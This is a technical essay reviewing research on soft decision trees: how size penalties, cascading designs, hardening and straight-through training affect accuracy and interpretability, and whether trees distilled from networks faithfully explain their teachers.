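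They assume that a tree with fewer nodes is easier to interpret. That is reasonable for someone who reads the whole tree, but explaining one decision requires reading only one path. A full tree with seven nodes has three tests on every path. An asymmetric tree with seven nodes could have one test on its shortest path and seven on its longest. If half of the remaining inputs left the long branch at each test, an input would go through about two tests on average, but the inputs that needed the most explanation would have the longest paths.

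A penalty can also limit a tree's size while all its nodes learn together. *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026) describes trees whose nodes can have more than two branches, with a penalty that starts once a soft count of the leaves exceeds a budget K. The count is

1 + Σⱼ αⱼ (Nⱼ − 1)

where αⱼ is the average probability of reaching node j and Nⱼ is the effective number of branches in use there.

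The count from this formula can differ greatly from the real number of leaves. In a tree with two branches per node and perfectly even splits, Nⱼ is 2 and the probabilities of reaching the nodes on each level add up to 1, so each level adds 1 to the count. An eight-level tree with 256 leaves therefore has a count of 9. The count is closer to the average number of decisions per input, which may be better for explaining single predictions. Once the tree is over budget, the penalty also favours uneven splits, so it works against the balance penalty that Frosst and Hinton used.

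### Features that nodes share

A soft tree may compute similar weighted sums at many nodes. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, noticed this kind of repetition when they rewrote a handwritten program for landing a simulated spacecraft as a tree. The program first computes how far to tilt and how much to hover, then uses both quantities to choose an action. In the tree version, the same tests appeared on several branches.

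A cascading decision tree computes such quantities once and reuses them. It chains two soft trees. The first routes the raw input, and each of its leaves stores a few linear formulas instead of a distribution. The formulas at the chosen leaf turn the input into a few intermediate features. The second tree routes on those features alone, and its leaves store fixed distributions over the actions. At prediction time, each tree uses only its most probable leaf.

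The saving comes from splitting one large table of weights into two smaller ones. A tree with M nodes and R input features needs M × R weights. If K shared features are enough, it needs K × R weights to compute them and M × K weights to use them. With 31 nodes, eight inputs and two shared features, the number of weights falls from 248 to 16 + 62 = 78. The split saves weights whenever K is less than MR / (M + R), which is about 6.4 here.

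Ding and colleagues say the smaller model remains as expressive. With the two small tables alone, this is true only if every split the tree needs is a combination of the same K weighted sums. Reducing eight inputs to two shared features, for example, cuts the number of independent split directions from eight to two. The cascading tree regains some flexibility because each leaf of the first tree has its own formulas, but these add parameters.

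In one example with four intermediate features, a cascading tree with two plus three levels has 222 parameters. Ding and colleagues claim this is about 35% fewer than an ordinary soft tree with five levels, which they say has 343. But their formula gives 407 for the ordinary tree, which matches the size in their results, so the cascading tree has about 45% fewer.

They tested how well both kinds of tree imitate an existing controller, averaging over five runs. Here are some of their results for the spacecraft task, which has eight inputs and four actions. The cascading trees had two intermediate features.

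| Tree | Levels | Parameters | Fidelity | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 4 | 199 | 85.4% | 58 |
| Soft | 5 | 407 | 87.6% | 191 |
| Soft | 7 | 1,655 | 88.9% | 194 |
| Cascading | 2 + 2 | 116 | 88.2% | 107 |
| Cascading | 3 + 2 | 216 | 90.4% | 200 |
| Cascading | 3 + 3 | 244 | 90.4% | 173 |

The cascading tree with 216 parameters was more faithful than the soft tree with 1,655. The rewards are harder to compare because they varied by more than 120 points around each average. The smallest cascading tree was slightly more faithful than the five-level soft tree but earned a much lower average reward. On CartPole, cascading trees reached 95.4% to 96.6% fidelity and soft trees 94.1% to 94.5%, but every tree earned the maximum reward.

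The spacecraft test probably favours the cascading design. The controller being imitated was the handwritten program, which uses two intermediate quantities, and the cascading trees had room for exactly two features. A neural network may not have such a compact structure. The results show that a cascading tree can imitate a rule with few parameters when the rule's structure matches the tree's, but not that it would imitate a network equally well.

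Ding and colleagues say that fewer parameters make a tree more interpretable, but most of the parameters they save are on branches that a reader following one decision never visits. Following one path through the five-level soft tree takes 40 multiplications, because the reader multiplies eight inputs by their weights at each of five nodes. The cascading tree with three plus two levels has about half as many parameters but takes 44 multiplications: 24 for the first tree, 16 for the two features and 4 for the second tree.

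The amount of arithmetic in a model seems to affect how easily people can interpret it. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes a study in which participants worked out the outputs of trees, logistic regressions and neural networks for given inputs. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), the models became harder to interpret as the number of operations grew.

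Shared features can still help if they have a clear meaning. When Ding and colleagues trained a cascading tree directly on CartPole, its intermediate features were roughly weighted sums of the pole's angle and angular velocity. The tree had learned something close to a known rule for the task, which pushes the cart right when three times the angle plus the angular velocity is positive. On MountainCar, they could only suggest that a mix of position and velocity might estimate the car's future or past position. They also found that repeated imitation runs gave noticeably different trees, so a feature's meaning may not carry over from one run to the next.

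Even a meaningful feature takes effort to learn. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports how long people took to answer questions as explanations became more complex in different ways. New concepts added around 20 seconds and extra length around 10, while repeating variables had no statistically significant effect. A cascading tree removes repetition by adding new concepts, so it may make a small tree harder to understand. Cascading seems more helpful for a large tree, because a reader who has learned two features can use them at every node of the second tree.

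## What is lost when a soft tree is turned into an ordinary one?

Penalties can make a soft tree simpler, but each node still sends every input down both branches, so someone who wants plain rules has to harden the tree. Hardening usually replaces the sigmoid with a yes-or-no test and the weighted sum with a single feature. A researcher can make either change alone, and the losses from the two can differ greatly.

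### The two changes

Silva and colleagues convert a trained soft tree as follows, before showing it to the participants in their user study:

1. At each node, keep the feature with the largest weight and set the other weights to zero.
2. Divide the node's threshold by the remaining weight, so that the node can compare the raw feature with a number.
3. Replace the sigmoid with a step, so that the input takes exactly one branch.
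4. At each leaf, keep only the action with the highest value.

Their printed formula for the first step picks the largest signed weight. With weights of 0.2 and −1.5, it would keep the first feature, although the second has far more influence if both have similar ranges. Paleja and colleagues describe the same procedure but pick the weight with the largest magnitude, which is probably what was intended. If the remaining weight is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality.

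Suppose a soft node favours the right branch when 0.6a + 0.5b > 0.55. The hardened node keeps only a, which has the larger weight, so its test is 0.6a > 0.55, or a > 0.917. An input with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 has a weighted sum of 0.75, so the soft node favours the right branch. The hardened node sends it left because 0.5 is below 0.917.

The step alone would not have changed which branch this input favors. With an inverse temperature of 1, the soft node sends it right with probability 0.55, and a hard test on the same weighted sum always sends it right. If the leaves hold classes, a tree with this single node gives the same answer either way. If they instead hold forces of −10 and +10 for steering a cart, the soft tree averages them and applies a force of about 1, while the hard oblique tree applies +10. After the second change, the tree applies −10.

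The second change can move a large share of the inputs to the other branch. If a and b are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the original test favours the right branch for half of the inputs and the hardened test for only 8%, so 42% change sides. Much of this happens because the threshold isn't adjusted when b is dropped, which is equivalent to setting b to zero even though its average is 0.5. Replacing b with its average gives 0.6a + 0.25 > 0.55, or a > 0.5, and only 21% of the inputs change sides. Silva and colleagues' procedure doesn't make this correction.

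The damage is greatest near the root. In an eight-level tree, a wrong turn in the bottom row sends an input to the neighbouring leaf, but a wrong turn at the root sends it to the half of the tree containing the other 128 leaves. Those leaves, and the tests above them, were trained mainly on different inputs. In the example, most inputs with b = 0.9 that went left during training had a below 0.17. After hardening, the left subtree also receives inputs with b = 0.9 and a anywhere up to 0.917. If three splits on a path each redirect 42% of their inputs independently, only about 20% of inputs still reach their original leaf.

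### What hardening costs in control tasks

Silva and colleagues measured the combined effect of both changes on four tasks: balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft, keeping two drones close to spreading wildfires, and fighting enemy units in a StarCraft II mini-game. For comparison, they also fitted ordinary trees to the recorded actions of the best model on each task. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

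| Task | Network | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | Distilled hard tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely lowered the reward in pole balancing and wildfire tracking, but on the lunar lander it lowered the reward by 186 points. Silva and colleagues nevertheless describe the hardened trees as competitive with the best network on the first two tasks, which is true only of pole balancing. Hardening also reduced the reward of their decision lists in StarCraft II from 11.3 to 0.7. The hardened trees still outperformed the distilled ones on every task, so hardening can be a better way to get a readable policy than distillation, though both are imperfect.

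In Paleja and colleagues' experiments, converting a soft tree was usually the worst way to get an ordinary one. Their six tasks, four of which involve driving, have continuous outputs, such as a steering angle. In the table below, the soft trees and the directly trained hard trees store constant outputs at their leaves. Two columns show ordinary trees distilled from a large network, one with DAgger, which also labels situations that the student reaches. The rewards are averages over five runs.

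| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | Distilled hard tree | Distilled with DAgger | Hard tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 | 155 | 777 | 984 |
| Lunar lander | 226 | −452 | −286 | 185 | 192 |
| Lane keeping | 465 | −43,526 | −359 | 395 | 374 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.9 | 68.1 | 123.2 | 121.5 | 120.5 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,248 | 665 | 503 | 1,249 | 1,272 |
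| Figure-8 road | 1,033 | 323 | 831 | 1,114 | 1,004 |

The pendulum comparison is unfair to hardening because the soft tree had only two leaves, while the directly trained tree had 32. Two leaves were enough for the soft tree because it could blend them into any force in between, but after hardening it could apply only two forces. On the driving tasks, the soft, hardened and directly trained trees all had 16 leaves, and hardening still greatly reduced performance.

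Results from a second set of trees show that the number of leaves can't be the only explanation. These trees have a linear formula at each leaf, and hardening doesn't change the formulas, so any loss comes from the splits. On the pendulum, the two-leaf soft tree scored 1,000 and its hardened version scored 84, but a two-leaf tree of the same form trained with hard single-feature splits from the start also scored 1,000. On the lunar lander, the soft tree scored 289, its hardened version −127, and the tree trained with hard splits 301. So good hard trees of this size existed, but hardening a good soft tree didn't find them.

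The hard trees distilled with DAgger did better than the directly trained ones on three tasks and worse on the other three. Someone who already has a good network can therefore distill it into a competitive hard tree without training a soft tree first. Plain distillation was much less reliable, even though most of its trees had 256 leaves.

*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* uses "information loss" to mean the gap between the policy that learned the task and the tree that people read. The paper shows a severe loss on a pendulum task, both for a hardened soft tree and for a tree distilled from a network. Marton's doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which includes this work, also expresses the loss as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. This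 allows comparison across tasks with different reward scales. Values above 0.8 usually count as large. For Paleja and colleagues' constant-leaf trees on the lunar lander, Cohen's d is about 4, though five runs are too few for a precise estimate.

### What if only the routing becomes hard?

These control experiments make both changes at once, so they can't show how much of the loss comes from each. Other studies keep the weighted sums and harden only the routing.

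The usual way to prepare a soft tree for conversion is annealing, which starts training with a small inverse temperature β and raises it gradually. By the end, most inputs go almost entirely to one branch at each split, so replacing the sigmoid with a step should change little. But if β rises too quickly, poor splits stay where they are, because a steep sigmoid is nearly flat for most inputs and provides little gradient to move them. If β stops too low, switching to a step still changes the tree's predictions.

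Karthikeyan, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Accurate Decision Trees with Bandit Feedback via Quantized Gradient Descent*, tested annealed trees on eight regression data sets. After conversion, these trees had higher error than a greedy CART tree on all eight and higher than plain linear regression on seven. On CTSlice, which has 384 features, the annealed trees' error was 12.20, compared with 5.78 for CART and 2.30 for the hard oblique trees the paper proposes. Karthikeyan and colleagues attribute the poor results to a steep loss in the final conversion, but they don't report the error before it, so some of the problem may lie in the annealed training itself.

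Their experiments with TEL show more clearly how accuracy depends on softness. In TEL, a soft tree, the setting γ controls how many leaves an input reaches. At γ = 0.01, an input reaches at most one or two. On the Letter data, accuracy fell from 95.21% at γ = 1 to 77.14% at 0.1 and 60.35% at 0.01. On Satimage, a set of satellite measurements, it fell only from 87.64% to 84.12%. (For a third set, PenDigits, two tables in the paper give different accuracies at γ = 0.01, 94.67% and 86.09%.) The trees were trained at each setting, so the figures also reflect the difficulty of training with nearly hard routing.

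Hardening the routing can also leave accuracy almost unchanged. Moayyedi and Yang's annealed tree scored slightly higher with hard oblique splits than their ordinary soft tree did. Tanno and colleagues' adaptive neural trees lost 0.01 points on CIFAR-10 when they followed only the more likely branches. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* reports that its soft tree, ProtoTree, becomes a hard one without losing accuracy.

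ProtoTree has two advantages for hardening. First, each node already tests for only one learned image patch, so hardening doesn't have to discard any features. Second, its routing probabilities can easily be close to 0 or 1. The node finds the part of the image closest to its patch, measures the distance d between the two in the network's features, and sends the image right with probability e^(−d). That probability is 0.90 for a close match with d = 0.1 and 0.05 for a poor match with d = 3. The split is nearly even only when d is near 0.69. If most images either clearly contain the patch or clearly lack it, the hard tree follows the path that already had most of the probability.

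The loss also depends on the type of output. A classifier's answer changes only when a different class scores highest, so small changes to the blend of leaves often have no effect. In regression and continuous control, every change to the blend changes the output. This fits Zeng and colleagues' observation that hardening tends to go well in classification. The Letter dataset is an exception, perhaps because with 26 classes, more inputs depend on several leaves for their answer.

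### Training with hard decisions

The gap at the end of training disappears if the tree makes hard decisions while it learns. Many methods do this with straight-through gradients, which use a step function for the prediction but treat the routing as smooth when computing the gradient. For example, if a weighted sum is 0.25 below its threshold, the input goes left, even if the right branch would give a lower loss. The step's slope is zero there, so the method uses the sigmoid's slope at −0.25, which is 0.246, and the update raises the sum slightly. The input keeps going left until the sum crosses the threshold.

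Paleja and colleagues use this method twice at every node, once to choose the feature and once to choose the branch. With weights of 0.6 for a and 0.5 for b, the node uses only a. But the gradient is computed through a softmax, which gives the two features shares of 0.52 and 0.48, so training still updates b's weight. If it overtakes a's, the node switches to b. Training also fits the threshold to the single-feature test that the node actually uses, which avoids poor cut-offs like 0.917.

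Turning a soft tree into an ordinary one makes its splits less flexible, which Paleja and colleagues offset with formulas at the leaves. On the lunar lander, a tree with 32 constant leaves scored 192. A tree with eight leaves scored 258 when each formula used two features, and 301 when each used all eight features. The shorter tree is easier to follow from root to leaf, but the reader must also understand a formula for each engine.

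*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* proposes SYMPOL, which also trains hard single-feature splits with straight-through gradients. SYMPOL stores a separate threshold for every feature at every node, so a node that switches features doesn't have to reuse a threshold meant for a different feature. After pruning, its trees average about 50 nodes, which the paper contrasts with the 1,000-node trees of VIPER, a policy distillation method.

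SYMPOL's tree is an ordinary tree throughout training, so nothing is lost at the end, but training is less stable. One update near the root can send many situations down a different path, and the mix of situations also changes as the policy improves. SYMPOL therefore collects more experience between updates as training goes on, and uses larger batches. It also uses an ordinary neural network to estimate future rewards during training, but the finished tree acts without that network.

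Karthikeyan and colleagues keep oblique splits but change how the tree combines the tests on a path. A soft tree multiplies the routing probabilities, so ten even splits give a leaf a path probability of about 0.001, and the gradients can become tiny. With hard tests, an input reaches a leaf at depth ten when all ten test results match the leaf's path, so the tree can count matches instead of multiplying. The gradient then contains a sum over the tests instead of a long product. At prediction time, an input passes through only one node per level, but the reader still has to interpret a weighted sum at each node.

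As Karthikeyan and colleagues describe it, Hehn and colleagues (2019) combine sigmoid splits and annealing with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step estimates how responsible each leaf is for the correct answer, like the leaf shares in a neural decision forest. The maximisation step adjusts the tree to fit those estimates. This gives the splits a smooth signal during training, but the result depends on how quickly β rises and how close to hard the routing is at the end. Karthikeyan and colleagues judged from published plots that these trees were about as accurate as their own, or less accurate, on four shared data sets.

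### Can a hard tree learn from true gradients?

A straight-through gradient is the gradient of a different function from the one that makes the predictions, so it can point the wrong way. *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* shows this with a five-level tree trained to imitate another tree of the same shape, starting with every parameter correct except the two weights at the root. Straight-through training settled on the wrong weights, while a method that blends the two best leaves for each input moved steadily towards the right ones.

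For classification, the paper avoids the problem by rewriting the hard tree as a network with ReLU units that gives each leaf a score. To compute a leaf's score, the network adds up the distance of every weighted sum in the tree from its threshold, then subtracts the distance for each test that points away from that leaf. Nothing is subtracted for the leaf that the hard tree would choose, so that leaf always has the highest score.

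If the root's sum in a two-level tree is 2 above its threshold, the left child's is 1 below and the right child's is 0.5 above, the distances from the thresholds add up to 3.5.

| Leaf | Tests that point away from it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| left, left | root (2) | 1.5 |
| left, right | root (2), left child (1) | 0.5 |
| right, left | right child (0.5) | 3.0 |
| right, right | none | **3.5** |

An ordinary tree with these tests goes right at the root and right again at the next node, so it reaches the same leaf. The scores change smoothly with the weights except at the thresholds, where the slope changes abruptly but the scores don't jump. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore train the network, and converting it to an ordinary tree at the end changes no predictions.

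The method doesn't always gain much accuracy from this. On three small data sets, it scored 90.2%, 99.8% and 78.5%, compared with 88.6%, 99.8% and 78.3% for Karthikeyan and colleagues' straight-through trees. The method's splits are also oblique. Each leaf of the finished classifier holds a single class, so the tree has no leaf distributions to compare with a teacher's probabilities.

The regression version needs more than one leaf to get a useful gradient. It starts by blending the four best leaves for each input and gradually reduces the number to one, then freezes the splits and adjusts only the formulas at the leaves. Each stage uses the true gradient of its own function, but the method never trains the splits under fully hard routing, so "approximation-free" describes it less completely than it describes the classifier. The method still works well in practice, with an error of 1.09 on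 CTSlice, compared with 1.45 for the same kind of tree trained with a straight-through gradient.

### Is a soft student still needed?

Three of Karthikeyan and colleagues' data sets also appear in Frosst and Hinton's study. The hard oblique trees in the table were trained from labels alone, some with Karthikeyan and colleagues' method and the others with TAO, which improves the nodes at one depth at a time while holding the rest of the tree fixed.

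| Data set | Distilled soft tree | Hard tree, straight-through | Hard tree, TAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.76% | 94.00% | 95.05% |
| Letter | 81.0% | 86.13% | 87.41% |
| Connect4 | 80.60% | 79.52% | 81.21% |

The studies may have divided the data differently, and the straight-through tree for Letter had ten levels while the soft tree had nine, so small differences mean little. Still, both hard trees, trained without a teacher, beat the distilled soft tree by at least five points on Letter. The three trees have similar scores on Connect4. The distilled soft tree has a clear lead only on MNIST, and much of that lead comes from its teacher, since Frosst and Hinton's soft tree scored 94.45% when trained on labels alone.

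These results weaken the case for training a soft tree as a step towards a hard one. Someone who wants single-feature rules can train them directly or distil the network into an ordinary tree, and Paleja and colleagues' results suggest that both usually work better than hardening. A hard oblique tree is another option if pictures of filters are acceptable. Its filters are no easier to read than a soft tree's, but each prediction depends on only one path.

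A soft tree is more accurate than an ordinary one when it can blend many leaves. At its softest setting in the comparison, TEL scored 95.21% on Letter, about nine points above the straight-through tree and close to the 95.9% of Frosst and Hinton's teacher. But across the data sets, the softer settings needed up to 17 times as much computation per prediction as the hard trees, and no single path explains a prediction that combines many leaves. Frosst and Hinton's tree loses the accuracy advantage because it uses only one leaf for each prediction.

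A fairer test of the soft student would compare it with a hard oblique tree trained on the same teacher's probabilities. Karthikeyan and colleagues' method should need little change for this, because its leaves can store a score for every class and it works with different loss functions. If the teacher raised the hard tree's MNIST accuracy by 2.31 points, as it did the soft tree's, the hard tree would reach 96.3% with straight-through training, within half a point of the soft student.

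## Does the tree explain the teacher or only itself?

A distilled tree, soft or hard, can replace the teacher network and make predictions itself. Alternatively, the teacher can keep making the predictions while people read the tree to find out the reasons for them.

Frosst and Hinton proposed the first use, and they write that the tree mimics the network's input-output function "but works in a completely different way". If that tree classifies an image as a 3, the reason is in the tree's own filters, because they produced the answer regardless of how the network would have classified the image.

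Distilled trees are also commonly used to explain the teacher. Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, distil models such as random forests into hard trees to interpret the original models. A tree used this way can misdescribe the teacher, which isn't a risk when the tree replaces the teacher and only has to explain its own predictions. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, accept that a replacement tree can explain its own predictions even if chance partly determined its structure. But they argue that the tree has to be reproducible if people expect it to explain something about the teacher.

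### From agreement to explanation

The argument for the second use has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The tree gives the same answers as the teacher.
2. People can see the tree's reasons for its answers.
3. Therefore, people can see the teacher's reasons for its answers.

A tree matches its teacher only to a degree, and high fidelity can hide the behavior a reader is looking for. Suppose a bank's network rejects everyone from one small district, which supplies 1% of applicants. A tree that ignores the district but otherwise copies the network has a fidelity of at least 99%. Someone who reads the tree will conclude that the district doesn't affect the network's decisions.

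Two trees can also be faithful to the teacher and still contradict each other. If each matches the teacher on 95% of inputs and their mismatches don't overlap, the trees disagree with each other on 10% of inputs. On each of those inputs, one of the trees explains an answer that the teacher didn't give.

The second premise is doubtful for soft trees, because there is so much to read at each node. But even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that models with the same answers compute them in the same way, which is false.

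An alarm that sounds when exactly one of two doors is open can work in at least three ways. One tree tests the front door and then the back door, another tests the back door first, and a third device counts the open doors and checks whether the count is one. All three give the same answer in all four possible situations, so comparing their answers cannot distinguish them. A reader of the first tree might say that the alarm checks the front door first, but that is false of the second tree, and the third device has no first test.

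Agreement on a limited set of inputs is weak evidence that a tree explains the network. Suppose a network approves loans for applicants who earn more than 30,000, and in the test data these are exactly the applicants who pay more than 900 in rent. A tree that tests only rent could then match the network on every test case, but it would wrongly imply that a rejected applicant could get approved by paying more rent. This mistake is easy to expose by testing both models on an applicant with a high income and a low rent, whom the network would approve and the tree would reject.

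A tree converted exactly from a ReLU network is a partial exception, because its tests come from the network's units and not just its outputs.

### Do repeated runs give the same tree?

If a tree's structure came from the teacher, distilling the same teacher several times should give similar trees. Ding and colleagues tested this with soft trees and cascading trees on pole balancing and the lunar lander. They trained each kind of student five times on the same 10,000 recorded episodes. The teachers were handwritten controllers, not networks. The lunar lander controller can be written as a tree, so they could compare the students' tests with the teacher's.

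The distance measure matches each node in one tree to the most similar node in the other and adds up the absolute differences between their weights. It then averages these sums over the nodes, in both directions. (The paper's definitions of the symbols count trees, not nodes, but matching nodes fits the rest of the description.) The table gives the average distance from a student to another student, to the teacher's tree and to random trees.

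| Task and student | Another student | Teacher's tree | Random trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing, soft, 3 levels | 0.21 | not available | 0.90 |
| Pole balancing, cascading, 2 + 2 levels | 0.19 | not available | 1.03 |
| Lunar lander, soft, 4 levels | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Lunar lander, cascading, 3 + 3 levels | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

On pole balancing, the students were fairly similar to each other. On the lunar lander, they were more than half as far from each other as from random trees. The students resembled the teacher even less. The soft students were only slightly closer to the teacher's tree than to random trees, and the larger cascading students were slightly further from it than from random trees. Yet these students chose the teacher's action about 85% and 90% of the time. The teacher's reasons were known and already in the form of a tree, but the students didn't recover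 them.

The measure can both understate and overstate the difference between two trees. It ignores where a node sits, so two trees with the same filters in a different order would count as identical. It can also treat equivalent splits as completely different. Kanoh and Sugiyama (2024), in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Differentiable Tree Ensembles*, point out that reversing the sign of every weight and the bias at a soft node, and swapping the two subtrees below it, leaves the tree's predictions unchanged. Weights of 0.75 and −0.25 then become −0.75 and 0.25, a distance of 2. Two runs from random starting weights could easily learn opposite versions of the same split, so some of the distance may come from such reversals.

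Ding and colleagues also compared how much importance three soft trees gave to the lander's eight inputs. The trees had five levels and the same training settings, and all three processed the same recorded episode. The comparison used three measures of importance:

- the sum of the filters along the path;
- the same sum with each filter weighted by its routing probability;
- the gradient of the tree's output with respect to each input.

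The first two measures have the same problem with reversed signs, because a reversed filter changes the sum even though the tree behaves identically. The gradient is unaffected because it depends only on the function the tree computes. Ding and colleagues report considerable differences between the trees on all three measures, so reversed filters can't fully explain them. They show these differences only in plots of one episode, so their size is hard to judge.

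The three trees had fidelities of 95.9%, 97.9% and 97.8%, which means that any two of them agreed on more than 93% of the test inputs. They still gave different accounts of which inputs mattered. (These fidelities are well above the 87.6% that the paper's main results give for five-level soft trees, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Ding and colleagues conclude that training a tree to imitate an agent is currently unsuitable for interpreting that agent. They prefer to train the tree as the policy from the start, so there is no teacher to explain.

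### Can more data fix the structure?

An ordinary greedy tree is unstable when two splits are almost equally good, because a slightly different sample can reverse their order and change everything below. Work on these trees addresses the problem by generating new inputs and labeling them with the teacher, which can make the sample as large as necessary to rank the splits reliably.

At each node, Zhou and colleagues compare the best split with its rivals and keep adding examples until a fresh sample would be unlikely to favour a rival. The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so if 10,000 examples leave a 30% chance that a new sample would reverse the order of two splits, about 60,000 are needed to reduce it to 10%.

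They tested the method on simulated data with five inputs and an almost tree-shaped rule, using a random forest as the teacher. They distilled the same forest 100 times at each of three limits on the number of examples per node. Only the highest limit, a million, gave the same five-level structure every time. In a companion experiment, the trees agreed with their forests on about 95% of cases on average, and raising the limit did not significantly change that figure. Fidelity was therefore already high when the structure still depended on the sample, so high fidelity did not indicate a stable structure.

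On real data, even half a million examples per split didn't always produce the same tree. Zhou and colleagues distilled a forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-question survey, and the most common tree appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions. That tree uses at most five of a patient's answers and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time.

Lu and Lee prove that the split chosen at a node converges to the best one as the number of examples grows. If every split converges, the whole tree does too. Their theorems assume a single best split, uniform sampling over the range of the inputs, and a greedy search to choose the split.

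The speed of convergence they claim looks too optimistic. For a feature that runs from 0 to 10, their approximate 95% interval for the split is only ±0.015 with 1,000 examples, and ten times narrower with 10,000. But they checked the interval on a function with a single jump, where the best split is unusually easy to locate. If the teacher's output rises steadily with the feature, the best split shifts with the make-up of the sample. The split still converges, but ten times as many examples make the typical error only about three times smaller.

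The method was very stable in a simulation where Lu and Lee distilled a forest into a tree with nine splits and resampled at each one. Eight splits used the same feature every time, and the ninth did so 97% of the time.

Lu and Lee's example with Boston house prices is more revealing because they distilled two teachers trained on the same data. In the tree distilled from the forest, the three most important features were the share of lower-status residents, the number of rooms and air pollution. In the tree distilled from a support vector machine, crime replaced pollution. Lu and Lee call all these interpretations reasonable and valid, and suggest choosing the forest's tree for a client who cares about the environment and the other for a client who cares about safety.

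If the trees explain their teachers, they can reasonably differ. But then neither is simply an explanation of house prices, and a client's interests are a poor reason to prefer one. The trees also differ in how much they explain. To keep them readable, Lu and Lee show only the top splits and omit the large subtrees below. The visible splits accounted for 74.5% of the total reduction in error in the forest's tree, but only 26.3% in the support vector machine's.

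Two branches of the support vector machine's tree contained no real houses. Uniform sampling covers every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur, so some splits can describe how the teacher treats houses that don't exist.

### Do the guarantees cover soft trees?

The theorems apply to hard trees with one feature per split, and their conditions mostly don't hold for soft trees. Gradient descent adjusts all of a soft tree's splits together instead of searching greedily at each node. Lu and Lee estimate that uniform sampling works for problems with fewer than about 20 continuous inputs, but sampling 784 pixels uniformly would produce only noise.

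A soft tree doesn't have a unique best setting either. Reversing the signs at any combination of nodes, and swapping the two branches below each one, gives an equivalent tree. A tree with D levels therefore has 2^(2^D − 1) equivalent versions, which is 8 for two levels, 128 for three and 2^255 for eight. These could all be treated as the same tree, but gradient descent can also settle on trees that aren't equivalent.

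More examples make the loss more accurate, but they don't solve this second problem, because the random starting weights can still determine which solution training finds. Ding and colleagues' five students learned from the same data, so their differences must have come from other sources of randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches.

There is some evidence that soft trees differ less than their weights suggest. Kanoh and Sugiyama trained pairs of soft forests from different random starts, then mixed their weights in varying proportions. If two forests have learned the same thing in a different arrangement, mixing them should lower accuracy unless the matching parts are lined up first. With 256 two-level trees per forest, the worst mixture lost 6.8 percentage points of test accuracy, averaged over 16 data sets. Lining up the trees reduced the drop to 0.8 points,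 and undoing sign reversals as well reduced it to 0.5.

Much of the difference between those forests therefore came from their arrangement. But every tree had 256 possible partners in the other forest, and the remaining loss grew with depth and fell with the number of trees. A single eight-level tree is the least favourable case on both counts, and it has too many versions (2^255) to search one by one. I don't know of a proof that distilled soft trees converge to a stable structure.

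Even a stable tree structure may come from the student's form and training method rather than from the teacher. Using the same starting weights and the same batches every time makes a soft tree perfectly reproducible, but this reveals nothing about the teacher. The lunar lander students also resembled each other more than they resembled their teacher. An unstable structure, however, is good evidence that its details don't come from the teacher.

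### Do other students inherit their teacher's explanations?

The September 2026 paper *Transferring Visual Explanations* suggests that this problem isn't limited to trees. Czufarow and Babin distilled large image classifiers into small ones and compared heatmaps of the image regions that most affected each prediction. They scored each heatmap by the share of its total that fell on the labelled object. The table shows their results for one student, ResNet-34, using the more detailed of their two kinds of heatmap.

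| Teacher | Teacher's heatmap score | Student's heatmap score | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.8% | 73.31% |
| ResNet-152 | 33.9% | 18.5% | 73.27% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 4.5% | 18.7% | 73.47% |
| ViT-L | 3.2% | 18.3% | 73.15% |

The teachers' scores differed by a factor of ten, but the student's score was almost the same with each of them, so its heatmaps seem to depend mainly on the student itself. The change in the heatmaps could not be detected from accuracy, which barely changed.

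The exception was a small vision transformer distilled from a large one, where all four of the student's heatmap scores came within 0.1 percentage points of its teacher's. Explanations may carry over when the two models have a similar design, although ResNet-34 and ResNet-152 also have similar designs and their scores stayed far apart. The match between the transformers is so close that the experiment needs repeating, especially as the paper reports no spread over repeated runs.

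Even matching scores wouldn't show that a student and its teacher respond to the same parts of an image. Two heatmaps can each have 20% of their total on a dog, one on its ears and the other on its legs. Czufarow and Babin compared heatmaps with the outlines of objects, not with the teacher's heatmaps.

They conclude that distillation passes on a model's broad focus more readily than its fine detail, but their results support this only weakly. On the coarser heatmaps, the ResNet-34 student rose from 6.3% to 8.3%, but a second table gives 9.2% for the same network before distillation. They also write that convolutional students consistently lost fine detail, although one of them, EfficientNet-B0, rose from 4.5% to about 6%.

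### What would count as evidence?

Fidelity can only support a claim about behaviour, namely that the tree gives the teacher's answer a certain share of the time on inputs like those in the test. A reader can still use the tree to predict what the network will probably do with a new input of the same kind, and to look for patterns in the network's answers that would be hard to spot otherwise.

A claim that the tree explains the teacher should cover the branch the reader is using, because a tree with 95% fidelity overall could disagree with the teacher on every input in a small branch. Small branches also need more test data than they usually get. If 20 test inputs reach a leaf and the tree matches the teacher on all of them, the true rate of disagreement there could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

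A tree can also help in choosing experiments to run on the network. If, according to the tree, a higher income would have changed a decision, one can raise the income and run the network again. The result is a fact about the network's behaviour, even if the tree was wrong.

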